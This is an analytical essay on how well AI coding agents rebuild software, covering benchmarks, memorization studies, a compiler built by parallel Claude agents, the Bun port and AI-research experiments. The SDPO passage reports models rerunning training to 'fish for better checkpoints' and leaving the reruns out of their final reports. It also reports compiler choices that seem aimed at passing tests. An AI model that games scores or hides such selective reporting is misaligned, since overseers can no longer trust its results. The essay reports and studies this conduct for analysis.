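Two benchmarks give the agent a specification instead of a running program. In RepoZero, from May 2026, the agent rebuilds a library in a different language from a description of the library's functions, and the score depends on whether the two versions produce the same output. This is the benchmark on which Claude Code did much worse when it could start sub-agents.

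*Zero2Repo*, from October 2026, is stricter. An agent has two hours, and a task counts as solved only if every hidden test passes. The agent gets the requirements and the names and inputs of the functions that the tests will call. Yang, Shi and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness on 17 tasks. They blocked code-hosting sites and used a scan to reject any submission that imported the original project.

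In the Codex harness, GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of 17 tasks. The 17 tasks took 4 hours and 13 minutes and cost $80.57 in total, or about 15 minutes and $5 each. On the two tasks it failed, it passed 505 of 507 tests and 308 of 320.

Most failures in the experiment look like those two. Of 306 runs, 134 succeeded. Another 121 produced a finished program that failed at least one test, and 95 of these passed at least 90% of the tests. The remaining 51 were never fully judged, mainly because they ran out of time (28) or ended without a submission (19). Both kinds of failure get a binary score of zero, but a program that misses one rule needs a very different remedy from a session that ends with nothing.

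The near misses also explain why the harness mattered so much here and so little in NL2Repo-Bench. GPT-6 Astra solved three fewer tasks in OpenCode than in Codex, but it passed more than 98% of the tests on all five tasks it failed in OpenCode. Its average share of tests passed would have been almost the same in both. When missing one rule fails a task, luck or small differences in how a harness prompts the model or checks its work can decide the result.

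### A year of scores

The table puts the results in order. Scores from different benchmarks can't be compared, because they count different things.

| Benchmark | What the score counts | Month | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo-Bench | Average share of tests passed | December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.2% |
| | | Listed in November 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% |
| | | Listed in November 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 75.3% |
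| ProgramBench | Programs passing every test | May 2026 | Nine models | 0% |
| | | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, with substitute | 2% |
| | | September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, with substitutes | 7% |
| | | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (from a mirror) | 19% |
| MirrorCode | Programs passing every test | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% |
| | | August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (secondhand) | 64% in Go, 61% in Ada |
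| Zero2Repo | Tasks passing every test | October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 88% |

The June figure for MirrorCode comes from The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, whose title refers to a single $2,600 run on a large program. The figure may not be comparable with the August scores, because the leaderboard leaves out the smallest programs, which the original paper included.

On ProgramBench, the share of solved programs roughly tripled every two to three months from June to November, if the mirror is accurate. The tests did not get easier, and the agents still could not see them. Better models found more of the cases themselves, as people who expect scale and training to close the gap would predict. Practice on deleted features, which Ye and colleagues gave MiMo-V2.5, is one way to speed this up.

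The remaining 81% is still a large share, so a buyer can't assume that an agent working alone will produce an exact replacement for an old program.

### Does failure follow length or unusualness?

Models should fail on unusual programs if training data limits them, and on long programs if small errors add up.

Models do worse on larger programs. In NL2Repo-Bench, Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code passed 51.8% of the tests on libraries of up to 1,500 lines, 44.5% on those up to 4,000 and 25.1% on larger ones. The decline was smaller on the tasks that RepoFactory generated. *From Repositories to Training Environments* sorted these into five groups by a measure of code size and number of outside libraries, and Qwen3.8-Max completed 23.0% of attempts in the smallest group and 13.4% in the largest. In ProgramBench, all the models did better on small command-line utilities and worst on large systems such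 as FFmpeg (486,000 lines) and PHP (278,000).

But length alone doesn't explain the failures, since Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, which has 61,461 lines. The programs that models failed to rebuild in MirrorCode aren't obscure either. Ruff is one of the most widely used Python tools. It has hundreds of separate checks, each with its own exceptions and wording, and the rebuilt program's output has to match all of them. A mathematics package can write the same answer as 2x + 2 or 2(x + 1), but only one of these matches the original's output. Email authentication follows several published standards with many special cases. These programs all seem to have many exact rules that an agent must discover one at a time, and ruff would have many even if its code were shorter.

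Yang, Shi and colleagues published the results of every *Zero2Repo* run. The table shows ten of the 17 tasks. The number of test groups roughly indicates how much each program has to do.

| Original project | What it does | Language | Groups of hidden tests | Solved by, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| itsdangerous | Signs data so that tampering shows | Python | 4 | 17 |
| pyotp | Generates one-time passwords | Python | 5 | 16 |
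| zroar | Stores large sets of integers compactly | Zig | 10 | 13 |
| balrogg | Recompresses audio files without loss | C | 10 | 5 |
| NLTK | Processes human language | Python | 7 | 3 |
| js-yaml | Reads and writes a common file format | TypeScript | 7 | 3 |
| git-lfs | Handles large files in version control | Go | 18 | 3 |
| Click | Helps build command-line programs | Python | 14 | 2 |
| sloptrim | Detects patterns in prose | Python and Node.js | 7 | 1 |
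| INSLIB | Computes position from motion sensors | C | 11 | 0 |

Click and NLTK are among the best-known Python projects, with many public examples, yet hardly any configurations rebuilt them perfectly. Thirteen rebuilt a specialized data structure in Zig, the young language Gemini 2.5 Pro failed with in the AkitaOnRails experiment. The results track the amount of work more closely than familiarity. An average of 14 configurations solved each of the four tasks with the fewest test groups, while two or three solved each of the two tasks with the most.

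Familiarity still has some effect. Yang, Shi and colleagues chose the first 11 tasks from long-established projects that models have very likely seen. Configurations succeeded in 100 of 198 attempts (51%) at those tasks and 34 of 108 (31%) at the other six. This gap is fair evidence for the training-data view, but it is hard to interpret. Eight of the 11 well-known projects are in Python, compared with one of the other six, so the effect of familiarity is hard to separate from the effect of language. The gap is also smaller for the top performer, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, which failed one task in each group.

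INSLIB, the only task that no agent solved, is mixed evidence on whether training data is the limit. The task involves navigation filters, a specialized area of mathematics with comparatively little public code. But the best attempt passed 316 of 320 tests, so at least one agent understood the subject well enough to get nearly all of it right. Five of the 18 configurations never submitted a program for it, which could be because of the two-hour limit as easily as the mathematics.

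NL2Repo-Bench offers another comparison within a single language, Python. Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code passed 59.8% of the tests for utility libraries and 19.7% for machine-learning libraries. Public Python code includes a lot of machine learning, so a shortage of training data is unlikely to explain the gap. Ding and colleagues suggest instead that agents struggle when they must reproduce complex algorithms, and do better when a library's packaging and dependencies are clearer.

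On this evidence, the number of exact behaviors explains more of the failures than the rarity of the subject. But these tasks are a weak test of the training-data view. Every original except MirrorCode's three private targets is a public program, and most have a conventional design. Even if the models rebuilt none of them from memory, the tasks contain few unfamiliar combinations of the kind that confused the models in nanochat. A fair test would compare pairs of programs with about the same number of rules, one with a conventional design and one whose requirements force an unusual design, using the same budget and visible tests for both.

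## Are the successes memory of the original code?

Gotree, the biology toolkit that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt in 14 hours, is a public program, as are nearly all the programs in the whole-program benchmarks. Training data drawn from GitHub probably includes many of them, some in several versions. Someone who thinks training data limits what models can build can therefore attribute every success to memory of the original code.

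A model might remember a program's code line by line, or it might remember the program's logic, such as which odd inputs a parser accepts, and express it in new code. Either kind of memory helps only with a program the model has read. General knowledge of how people write parsers, learned from thousands of examples, can also help with a new one. ProgramBench, MirrorCode and Zero2Repo all keep the original code away from agents while they work, but no benchmark can remove what a model learned in training.

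### Asking a model what it remembers

A simple check is to ask a model something it could hardly know without having seen the project. In *The SWE Bench Illusion*, researchers gave models the text of bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, without access to the project's files, and asked which file contained the bug. The models named the right file up to 76% of the time, compared with up to 53% for projects outside SWE-bench.

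Bug reports often mention the part of the program that failed, which presumably explains much of the 53%. The other 23 points suggest that models know the SWE-bench projects unusually well. They could know them this well without having memorized the benchmark, because it draws on only 12 projects, all popular, whose layout a model would learn anyway. When asked for the corrected function itself, the models also gave answers that shared much more text with the real fix on SWE-bench Verified than on similar benchmarks.

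Epoch AI screened MirrorCode's target programs for signs that models had memorized them. Agents rebuilt several programs that passed the screen and failed to rebuild some that showed evidence of memorization. Epoch AI concluded that memorization did not dominate the results, but could not rule out that it helped. Rein and the other developers expect the same abilities to carry over to codebases that models have never seen.

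Epoch AI's observations show that agents can succeed without detectable memory of a program and can fail with it, but not how much memory helps. If agents rebuilt nine out of ten remembered programs and four out of ten others, both observations would be true and memory would still make a large difference. Measuring that difference requires comparing the success rates of the two groups for programs of similar size.

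Claude Fable 5 reportedly did almost as well in Ada as in Go. An agent can't copy remembered Go or Rust code into an Ada program. It has to translate the code or write new code from what it knows of the program's behavior. The Ada result therefore counts against recitation as the main source of the model's success, though the model might still have remembered the logic.

A reader commenting on Epoch AI's newsletter raised a subtler objection, that the rebuilt programs are collections of standard functions with "droves of examples in the training data" and little architecture to work out. If so, the models did not need to remember gotree, because they had seen code for most of its 40-odd commands elsewhere. That is plausible for gotree but less plausible for pkl, the configuration language, because all the parts of an interpreter have to represent every value in the same way. Models also rebuilt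 pkl but struggled with ruff, even though ruff, with its hundreds of separate checks, looks more like a collection of small functions.

### Comparing models with and without the code

A stronger test compares two versions of a model, only one of which was trained on the code in question. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, ran this test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish intermediate versions. They compared the 32-billion-parameter model before and after a late stage of training on a known collection of text and code.

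From that collection they sampled up to 5,000 functions for each set of code. The functions were 10 to 50 lines long, and another model had judged that they contained meaningful logic, such as business rules. Both versions of Olmo received the function's name and inputs, along with up to 250 tokens of the code before it, and had to write the rest. A coding agent then ran the original function and both attempts on about ten inputs and compared the results:

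similarity = (inputs on which the attempt behaves like the original) / (inputs tried).

Meeus and colleagues call a function functionally memorized if the later model's attempt scores at least 0.8, the earlier model's attempt scores below 0.8, and the text of the later attempt differs substantially from the original. One such function held fixed values for particular cities. The later model reorganized the code completely but matched the original on 80% of inputs, while the earlier model matched it on none.

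Between 1.0% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions, with the highest rates in C and Rust. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, the range was 0.7% to 2.8%. Comparing text would have missed 92.2% of the functions that the 32-billion-parameter model reproduced by this measure of behavior. A screen for matching text alone can therefore clear a program whose logic the model can reproduce.

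The rates are low, even though the models saw the real code leading up to each function, which an agent rebuilding a program does not see. At 1.0% to 3.4%, 5 to 17 functions in a 500-function program would come from this kind of memory. But the models behind the best whole-program scores are probably much larger than Olmo, and larger models memorize more. The 32-billion-parameter model's rates were 20% to 70% higher than the smaller one's. If each further increase of that size had the same effect, a model with about 100 times as many parameters would reach 6% to 17% in C and Rust. This is only a rough estimate, because two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

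The comparison is also imperfect, as Meeus and colleagues acknowledge. The later version had trained on much more than the sampled functions, so it may have become better at programming in general, which would make the measured rates too high. But some of the same code had already appeared earlier in training, and the method didn't count any functions the earlier version had memorized from then.

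Memory may help more with well-known programs than with the average function, because well-known programs have many copies and imitations. In Python, the functions whose behavior the model reproduced without copying the text had about 83 near-duplicates in the training data with similar meaning but different wording, compared with 14 for the remaining functions. But a model trained on 83 versions of a routine has also learned how people write that routine, so memory and ordinary learning are hard to tell apart here.

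*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) controlled exposure more tightly by training small models from scratch on web text containing different numbers of copies of MATH, a set of mathematics problems. According to the paper's scaling laws, even one copy let models predict the test's text better than unlimited clean training should allow. Further training on fresh text reduced the effect. Whether a model could recite a solution depended partly on the solution's length, and in some conditions recitation declined exponentially.

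The models had at most 344 million parameters and the test contained no software, but length matters even more for programs. At ten tokens a line, gotree's 16,000 lines come to about 160,000 tokens. A model that recalled 99.99% of them correctly would still make about 16 errors, any of which could stop the program from working. But an agent that can see the tests might fix all 16, so partial recall could save it a great deal of work. Comparing performance with and without exposure to the original code is therefore more informative than testing whether a model can recite it.

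### Trying code that models have not read

Benchmark makers can also test models on code that could not have been in their training data. SWE-rebench (2026) collects new repair tasks from GitHub each month and flags a model's score if any of the tasks are older than the model. Its February 2026 set has 57 problems from 46 projects. The table compares models' scores on this set with the same models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks have been public since 2023. The SWE-bench Verified scores come from Sharma and colleagues' study of rare languages.

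| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, February 2026 tasks | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 65.3% | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 62.8% | 15.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 58.5% | 18.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 60.7% | 18.5 |

We would expect a drop of 14 to 18 points if models remembered some of the older fixes, but also if the February tasks were harder. The same model, Kimi K2.5, scored 37.9% on the January tasks and 58.5% on the February ones, a larger difference than any gap in the table. Between the two months, SWE-rebench had removed its limit of 80 steps per task and begun telling models the names of functions that some tests would call. With only 57 tasks, each score has a margin of about 13 points either way from the choice of tasks alone. The two columns probably also come from different harnesses.

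The dates guarantee only that the fix is new. The 46 projects are public, and models have probably read earlier versions of most of them. SWE-rebench therefore tests whether models remember answers, but it is a weak test of how they would perform on an unfamiliar codebase.

Private code solves that problem. SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended for a time, includes held-back tasks and tasks from commercial codebases. According to Codesota (2026), a site that collects benchmark scores, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 23% on Pro, after more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Pro is harder by design, so most of that gap of nearly 50 points may be unrelated to memory. It would be more useful to compare one model's scores on Pro's public and commercial tasks, using the same harness, because a model can't have read the commercial tasks in public code. This comparison would matter more now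 that scores on Pro have risen steeply. Real-SWE, which uses private business code, has the same problem as Pro because its requests also leave much unstated.

*LongCLI-Bench* (2026) selected 20 long tasks from more than 1,000 computer science assignments and real workflows, partly to avoid contamination from GitHub. The tasks included building programs from scratch and adding features. In February 2026, even the strongest agents passed fewer than 20% of them. This is consistent with models depending on familiar code, but the benchmark had no matching set of familiar tasks for comparison. Students also post their coursework online, so some solutions may have been in the training data.

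### Famous and lesser-known projects in Zero2Repo

Zero2Repo comes closer to a like-for-like comparison, because all its tasks went through one pipeline and had the same strict pass mark. The first 11 tasks come from famous projects. Yang, Shi and colleagues disguised the names (the command-line library Click became Optlyn, for example), but they note that a model may still recognize a project. The table counts the tasks solved by the eight configurations that solved at least nine of the 17.

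| Model and harness | First 11 tasks, from famous projects | Last 6 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 10 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, OpenCode | 10 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenCode | 8 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 9 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Code | 7 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, OpenCode | 7 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Sol, Codex | 5 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, OpenCode | 6 | 3 |

Together these eight solved 70% of the famous tasks and 56% of the others. The ten weaker configurations solved 35% and 12%. GPT-6 Sol in Codex did better on lesser-known projects than on famous ones.

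The numbers are too small to show whether fame helps a particular model. If the two failures of GPT-6 Astra in Codex had fallen on the 17 tasks at random, at least one would have landed among the last six 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode failed three tasks, two of them among the last six, and chance alone would produce a result at least that lopsided 27% of the time:

[C(6, 2) × C(11, 1) + C(6, 3)] / C(17, 3) = (165 + 20) / 680 ≈ 0.27.

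A model would have to solve all 11 famous tasks and fail three of the other six before the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

Pooling the configurations doesn't solve this, because they all attempted the same six projects, and those six look harder. They average 371 hidden tests in 9.5 groups, compared with 324 tests in 7.9 groups for the famous projects. Since success in this benchmark falls as the number of groups rises, we would expect even a model with no memory of any of the projects to score lower on these six. No configuration completed INSLIB, one of the six.

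It's also unclear how new the six are, since Yang, Shi and colleagues don't date them. One stores memory for coding agents, so it's probably recent. Another, zroar, implements roaring bitmaps, a published data structure that programmers have written in many languages, so a model could have learned the method well even if zroar wasn't in its training data.

Almost every configuration failed to rebuild Click fully, even though it is the sort of heavily copied code that a model should remember best. Memory might even hurt here, because Click exists in many versions and a model that recalled the wrong one could miss a few exact rules while getting almost everything else right. Yang, Shi and colleagues did not trace individual failed tests to their causes, so this is only a possibility.

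### How much could memory explain?

We can estimate a rough upper limit on the effect of memory by attributing the whole of each gap to it. In Zero2Repo, the 18 configurations together had 100 successful attempts at the famous projects. At their success rate on the other six projects, they would have had about 62, so memory could account for up to 38% of those successes. For the two best configurations, the same calculation gives between 16 and 17 successes instead of 20, so memory could account for up to about a sixth. On repairs, the gap between SWE-bench Verified and SWE-rebench is 18% to 24% of the Verified score.

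These shares are probably too high, because the less familiar tasks also seem to have been harder. They could be too low if the models had also trained on the lesser-known projects. Memory of particular programs probably explains a minority of the successes, and a smaller share of the strongest models' successes. That is enough to distort a leaderboard, but agents would still rebuild many programs without that memory.

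A developer could settle the question by adding code to a model's training, since removing gotree would mean finding every copy, translation and tutorial based on it. The developer could obtain 100 finished programs that nobody had ever published, make two copies of a model, and train one further on the source code of 50 programs and the other on the remaining 50. Both copies would then try to rebuild all 100 without the source. Only one copy would have trained on each program, so differences in difficulty between programs would cancel out. The extra successes on programs a copy had trained on would measure how much reading the source code helps.

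If the experiment compared separate groups of familiar and unfamiliar programs, it would need about 85 programs in each group to reliably detect a fall in success from 75% to 55%. It would need fewer if it tested a familiar and an unfamiliar copy of each program. The next release of Zero2Repo will have 30 to 50 tasks, which is too few to compare separate groups. Yang, Shi and colleagues plan to draw later versions from newly published projects and, where possible, private ones.

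Outsiders can test for memorization without training a model. They could change some of the rules in a public program, such as its default sort order or the way it rounds numbers, and update the documentation and tests to match. An agent that works from the evidence it is given should follow the new rules. If it relies on memory, some of its mistakes should match the original program's behavior, much as models writing ThonPy kept counting from 0. Counting those mistakes would show how often memory overrode the evidence, but the test would miss an agent that remembered the program and still checked each rule.

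## What happens when there is no finished program to copy?

Whether or not Claude Opus 4.7 remembered gotree, it could compare its work with the original program. Any command that behaved differently was wrong, so nobody had to decide what the correct behavior was. But companies often pay for new software because no existing program does what they want. People who think the limit is specifying and checking software believe large, novel projects are hard more because there is no original to compare against than because of gaps in the training data.

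### Deciding what the program should do

In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, made the classic argument that specifying, designing and testing the idea of a program is harder than expressing it in code. That idea includes the data the program keeps, how its parts depend on each other and what it must do in every case. Brooks called the difficulties that come from the idea essential and those that come from the tools of the day accidental. Better programming languages had already removed much of the accidental difficulty, so Brooks expected no single development to make programmers ten times as productive within a decade.

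A short calculation lies behind the prediction. If writing code takes a share *a* of a project and a tool makes that part *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

times as fast. When code costs no time at all, this is 1 / (1 − a), so a tenfold gain is possible only if coding took at least nine-tenths of the work. If it took 40%, free code makes the project about 1.7 times as fast.

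Suppose the hospital asks an agent to write software that plans its operating rooms in a new way. When an operation overruns by an hour, the software could cancel the last patient, keep the nurses late or move the next operation to another room. Each rule may need little code, but no test can show which is right until the surgeons, nurses and managers agree on one. The agent can pick a rule and write tests that check for it, and those tests will pass even if the rule is wrong.

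Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that programmers mainly produce an understanding, which he called a theory, of how the program relates to the part of the world it serves. Someone who has the theory can explain why each part is as it is and can see how to meet a new demand. Naur described a group that set out to extend another group's compiler. It had the code, full documentation and advice from the original programmers, but it often proposed changes that ignored what the design already offered. The original programmers saw the problem at once. An AI agent that reads a long specification at the start of a session is in the same position as the group extending the compiler, and a new product may have no original programmers to correct it.

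The present-day version is based on measurements of AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with easily verified results and how it performs on open-ended ones. Their main example is a study by Kirgis and others that all three co-authored, so the two works count as one piece of evidence.

Brooks recommended quick prototypes because clients seldom know what they want until they have used something, and this points to a weakness in the argument. If an agent can build a working scheduler in an afternoon, the hospital can try five rules for overruns in a week and keep the one its staff find acceptable. Faster coding may therefore shorten the deciding too. The formula leaves this out because it treats deciding and coding as separate. Busy hospital staff still have to take the time to judge each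 version, though.

Several large projects from 2026 show how much the means of checking the work matters. The comparison is rough because the projects differ in many other ways, including model, budget and kind of work.

| Project | What the agents could check against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A C compiler | Test suites and an established compiler | Builds Linux, with some help from the established compiler |
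| Port of Bun to another language | The old code and its tests | Merged after 11 days |
| Rebuild of GitHub's Copilot agent software | The product already in use | Done in about three and a half months |
| A new way of training language models | A score that varied from run to run | 15% of a human method's gain, at best |
| Two research papers | Reviews by AI models | Experts rejected both |

### A compiler with another compiler beside it

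Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic that ended in February 2026. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6, without internet access, wrote a C compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. Each agent claimed a task by saving a small file that named it, worked on its own copy of the project and merged the result. The finished compiler has 100,000 lines of Rust, builds a working Linux for three processor families, and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

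Work stalled when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A test suite has hundreds of separate tests, so each agent could take a different failure, but the kernel is one enormous test. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini got past this by using GCC, the standard open-source C compiler, as a reference. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel ran, the fault was not in the files the new compiler had built. If it broke, the test program compiled some of those files with GCC and tried again. Halving the suspect files each time would find one bad file among 2,000 in about 11 builds, since 2¹¹ = 2,048. The agents could then locate faults as well as detect them, and work on different ones at once.

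Carlini made a few design decisions and left the rest to the agents. Most of Carlini's effort went into finding good test suites, writing scripts to build real programs, watching for mistakes and adding tests to catch them. Carlini warns that the check on the agents' work has to be nearly perfect, or they will solve the wrong problem.

GCC also did some of the compiler's work. An ordinary PC starts Linux in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux limits the start-up code for that mode to 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it uses GCC for this step. Carlini's demonstration also used GCC's assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program. Even with all its optimizations switched off, GCC produces more efficient programs than the new compiler does.

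Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the project's code and history in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He judged it a competent textbook compiler of the kind a strong undergraduate team might build, and saw nothing novel in it. The design resembles LLVM's down to the names of some operations, and Lattner thinks Claude effectively translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust. This is what the training-data view predicts. He also noticed choices that seemed to aim at passing the tests instead of handling C in general, and concluded that AI does best where success is measurable. Tests can't guide an agent towards a new abstraction, because nobody can write tests for an abstraction until someone has thought of it.

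Jones found this same compiler very poor at spotting faulty programs. Jones blamed the scarcity of faulty programs in public code, but the way the agents worked suggests another cause. Carlini's checks mostly tested whether correct programs compiled and ran, so they rarely penalized the compiler for accepting faulty ones. GCC, which rejects faulty programs, could have supplied the missing check. The two explanations could be tested by running the agents again with a few thousand faulty programs and GCC's result on each. If the weakness disappeared, Jones's explanation would be hard to maintain.

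### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version alone in a year, in the language Zig, starting with a line-for-line port of part of another project. Bun's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) explains that the project left Zig because JavaScript frees unused memory automatically, Zig leaves that to the programmer, and mixing the two regularly caused leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner did much of the Rust port with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

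A Russian-language news report, *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), describes how Bun was ported from Zig to Rust. The port covered 535,496 lines of Zig and took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once. One agent wrote code, two others looked for errors in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The Rust version passed the entire old test suite on six platforms before the team merged it, and the team did not delete or skip any tests. At list prices, the model's work would have cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three developers would have needed about a year.

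The agents porting Bun had more information than in any of the benchmarks that rebuild whole programs, because they could read the original code as well as compare behavior. Nobody had to decide what Bun should do. People chose the target language, decided how to divide the work and put the code through 11 rounds of security checks after the merge.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asks why anyone should trust a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig version to check a million lines that nobody has reviewed. Tests do often miss bugs that appear only when certain events coincide, as many of Bun's memory bugs did. The Rust compiler gives the port a check that the old program never had, but the protection is partial because about 4% of the new code, some 27,000 lines, is in sections marked "unsafe", where Rust relaxes its rules. The team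 says the new version fixes 128 bugs from the old one and had 19 known regressions (things that used to work and stopped), which it says it has also fixed. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Sumner works for the company that sells Claude and Kelley's language lost a prominent user.

The port also moved work to people, who had to decide which changes to accept. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, checked the project on July 27, more than ten weeks after the merge. Bun had not released a stable version since May 12, although it had released at least one in almost every month since 2022. The number of changes proposed by the project's own bot and awaiting a decision had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. This suggests that agents were proposing changes faster than the team could judge them. The delay doesn't mean that the Rust version failed, because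 it was already running inside Anthropic's Claude Code by then.

GitHub's rebuild of the software behind its Copilot agent was larger and slower. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that it came to more than 800,000 lines of Rust and took about three and a half months. One engineer led most of the work, with a team in support, and put the AI bill at about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the same job would have taken a whole team a year or two by older methods. The old software already contained most of the decisions about what a Copilot agent does, so this project also had a reference to work from.

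### An exact check without an answer to copy

Mathematics in 2026 shows that AI can go beyond what people have already made, which a compiler and two rewrites can't show. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026) describes an AI-generated proof that the fastest way to multiply two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes a number of steps that grows as n^2.25 and no more slowly. Decades of human work had brought the exponent down to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the answer to be 2, so the published literature would have pointed a model towards the wrong number. No text in the training data contained the result. However, the problem had a precise statement and the proof language Lean could confirm the answer, whereas a hospital's scheduling problem has no equivalent theorem to prove. The result is strong evidence against the idea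 that a model can only rearrange what it has read, at least where a machine can recognize success.

### A score is weaker than a reference

In some well-documented cases in AI research, agents had to find something that was in neither their training data nor a reference program. AI research is also similar to software development, because most of the work is programming.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report an experiment by Epoch AI. It took a recent human invention called SDPO, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and asked two models that had never seen the paper to come up with something as good. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and a strong existing method to beat. Epoch AI then compared each result with the human one:

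share of the gain = (agent's score − starting score) / (SDPO's score − starting score).

GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and part of the gain came from outside the task's scope. Accounting for both lowers the figure to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods the model had access to. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

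The agents in this experiment had a score to aim at, so a missing check can't fully explain their failure. But the score was a poor guide. Training runs differ by chance, so an agent that repeats a useless method and keeps the best run will see its score go up. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of σ, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5σ above the mean, and the best of twenty about 1.9σ. Both models repeated runs and kept the best one. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it was rerunning "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and neither model made the reruns clear in its final report. A reference program avoids this problem, because a wrong answer still won't match it when repeated.

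While Epoch AI was finishing the study, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, so the study is also a small test of training-data coverage. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, so knowing the method helped, but it still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and abandoned it after several poor results. Fable 5 also failed to match the original when it had the paper's full text. On this task, the models had trouble making a method work even when they knew what it was, and neither missing data nor a missing specification explains that very well.

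### When only judgment can settle it

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the score as well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, they gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished research papers and had original authors grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models take on and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives in use has drifted from its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for computing.

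The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Of the eleven colleagues who had answered a survey question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the research was poor, and the papers received a 2 and a 1 on a scale where 6 is a strong acceptance.

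The agents' early ideas resembled the ones the human authors had started with, but the agents lacked persistence with a good idea and a sense of what would count as a fair test of it. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, based on evidence from small or hand-made datasets, and never changed direction afterwards. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

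The agents' papers fell short despite plenty of feedback. Another copy of the model reviewed successive drafts, seeing only the paper itself, and the agents sent some drafts to outside AI reviewing tools. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human graders later named. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The AI reviews listed fatal problems next to trivial ones, which may be why the agents treated them alike. Nobody knows how good the reviewers were, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as perceptive.

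Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness and saw nearly all the same failures, so the first model and its harness are unlikely to be the whole cause. The models were from the middle of 2026 and there has been progress since, but more recent evidence points the same way. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two in the title, which lead its index of general capability.

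Few benchmarks cover open-ended software work, because someone has to devise a way to grade each task. For each Zero2Repo task, an original project supplied the expected results, so Yang, Shi and colleagues needed only one or two hours of inspection per task. They contrast it with FrontierSWE, a set of 17 open-ended engineering and research problems on which agents have 20 hours each. Experts devised every problem, so enlarging the set takes a lot of expert work. FrontierSWE leaves the method open, but it still uses hidden graders based on someone's decision about what counts as success. In a new product, making that decision is often the hardest part.

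### Practice follows the checks

Supporters of the training-data view can accept all these results and explain them differently. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which is easiest to automate where a program can check the answer. Developers have therefore given models enormous amounts of practice on the kinds of task that agents now do well, including the manufactured tasks built from deleted features and whole projects. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026), the company's account of training a model for office work, notes that research on this stage of training has so far concentrated on verifiable tasks, with coding taking the largest share. On this view, agents fail at open-ended work because they have hardly practised it, and the lack of an automatic check matters mainly because it kept such work out of training.

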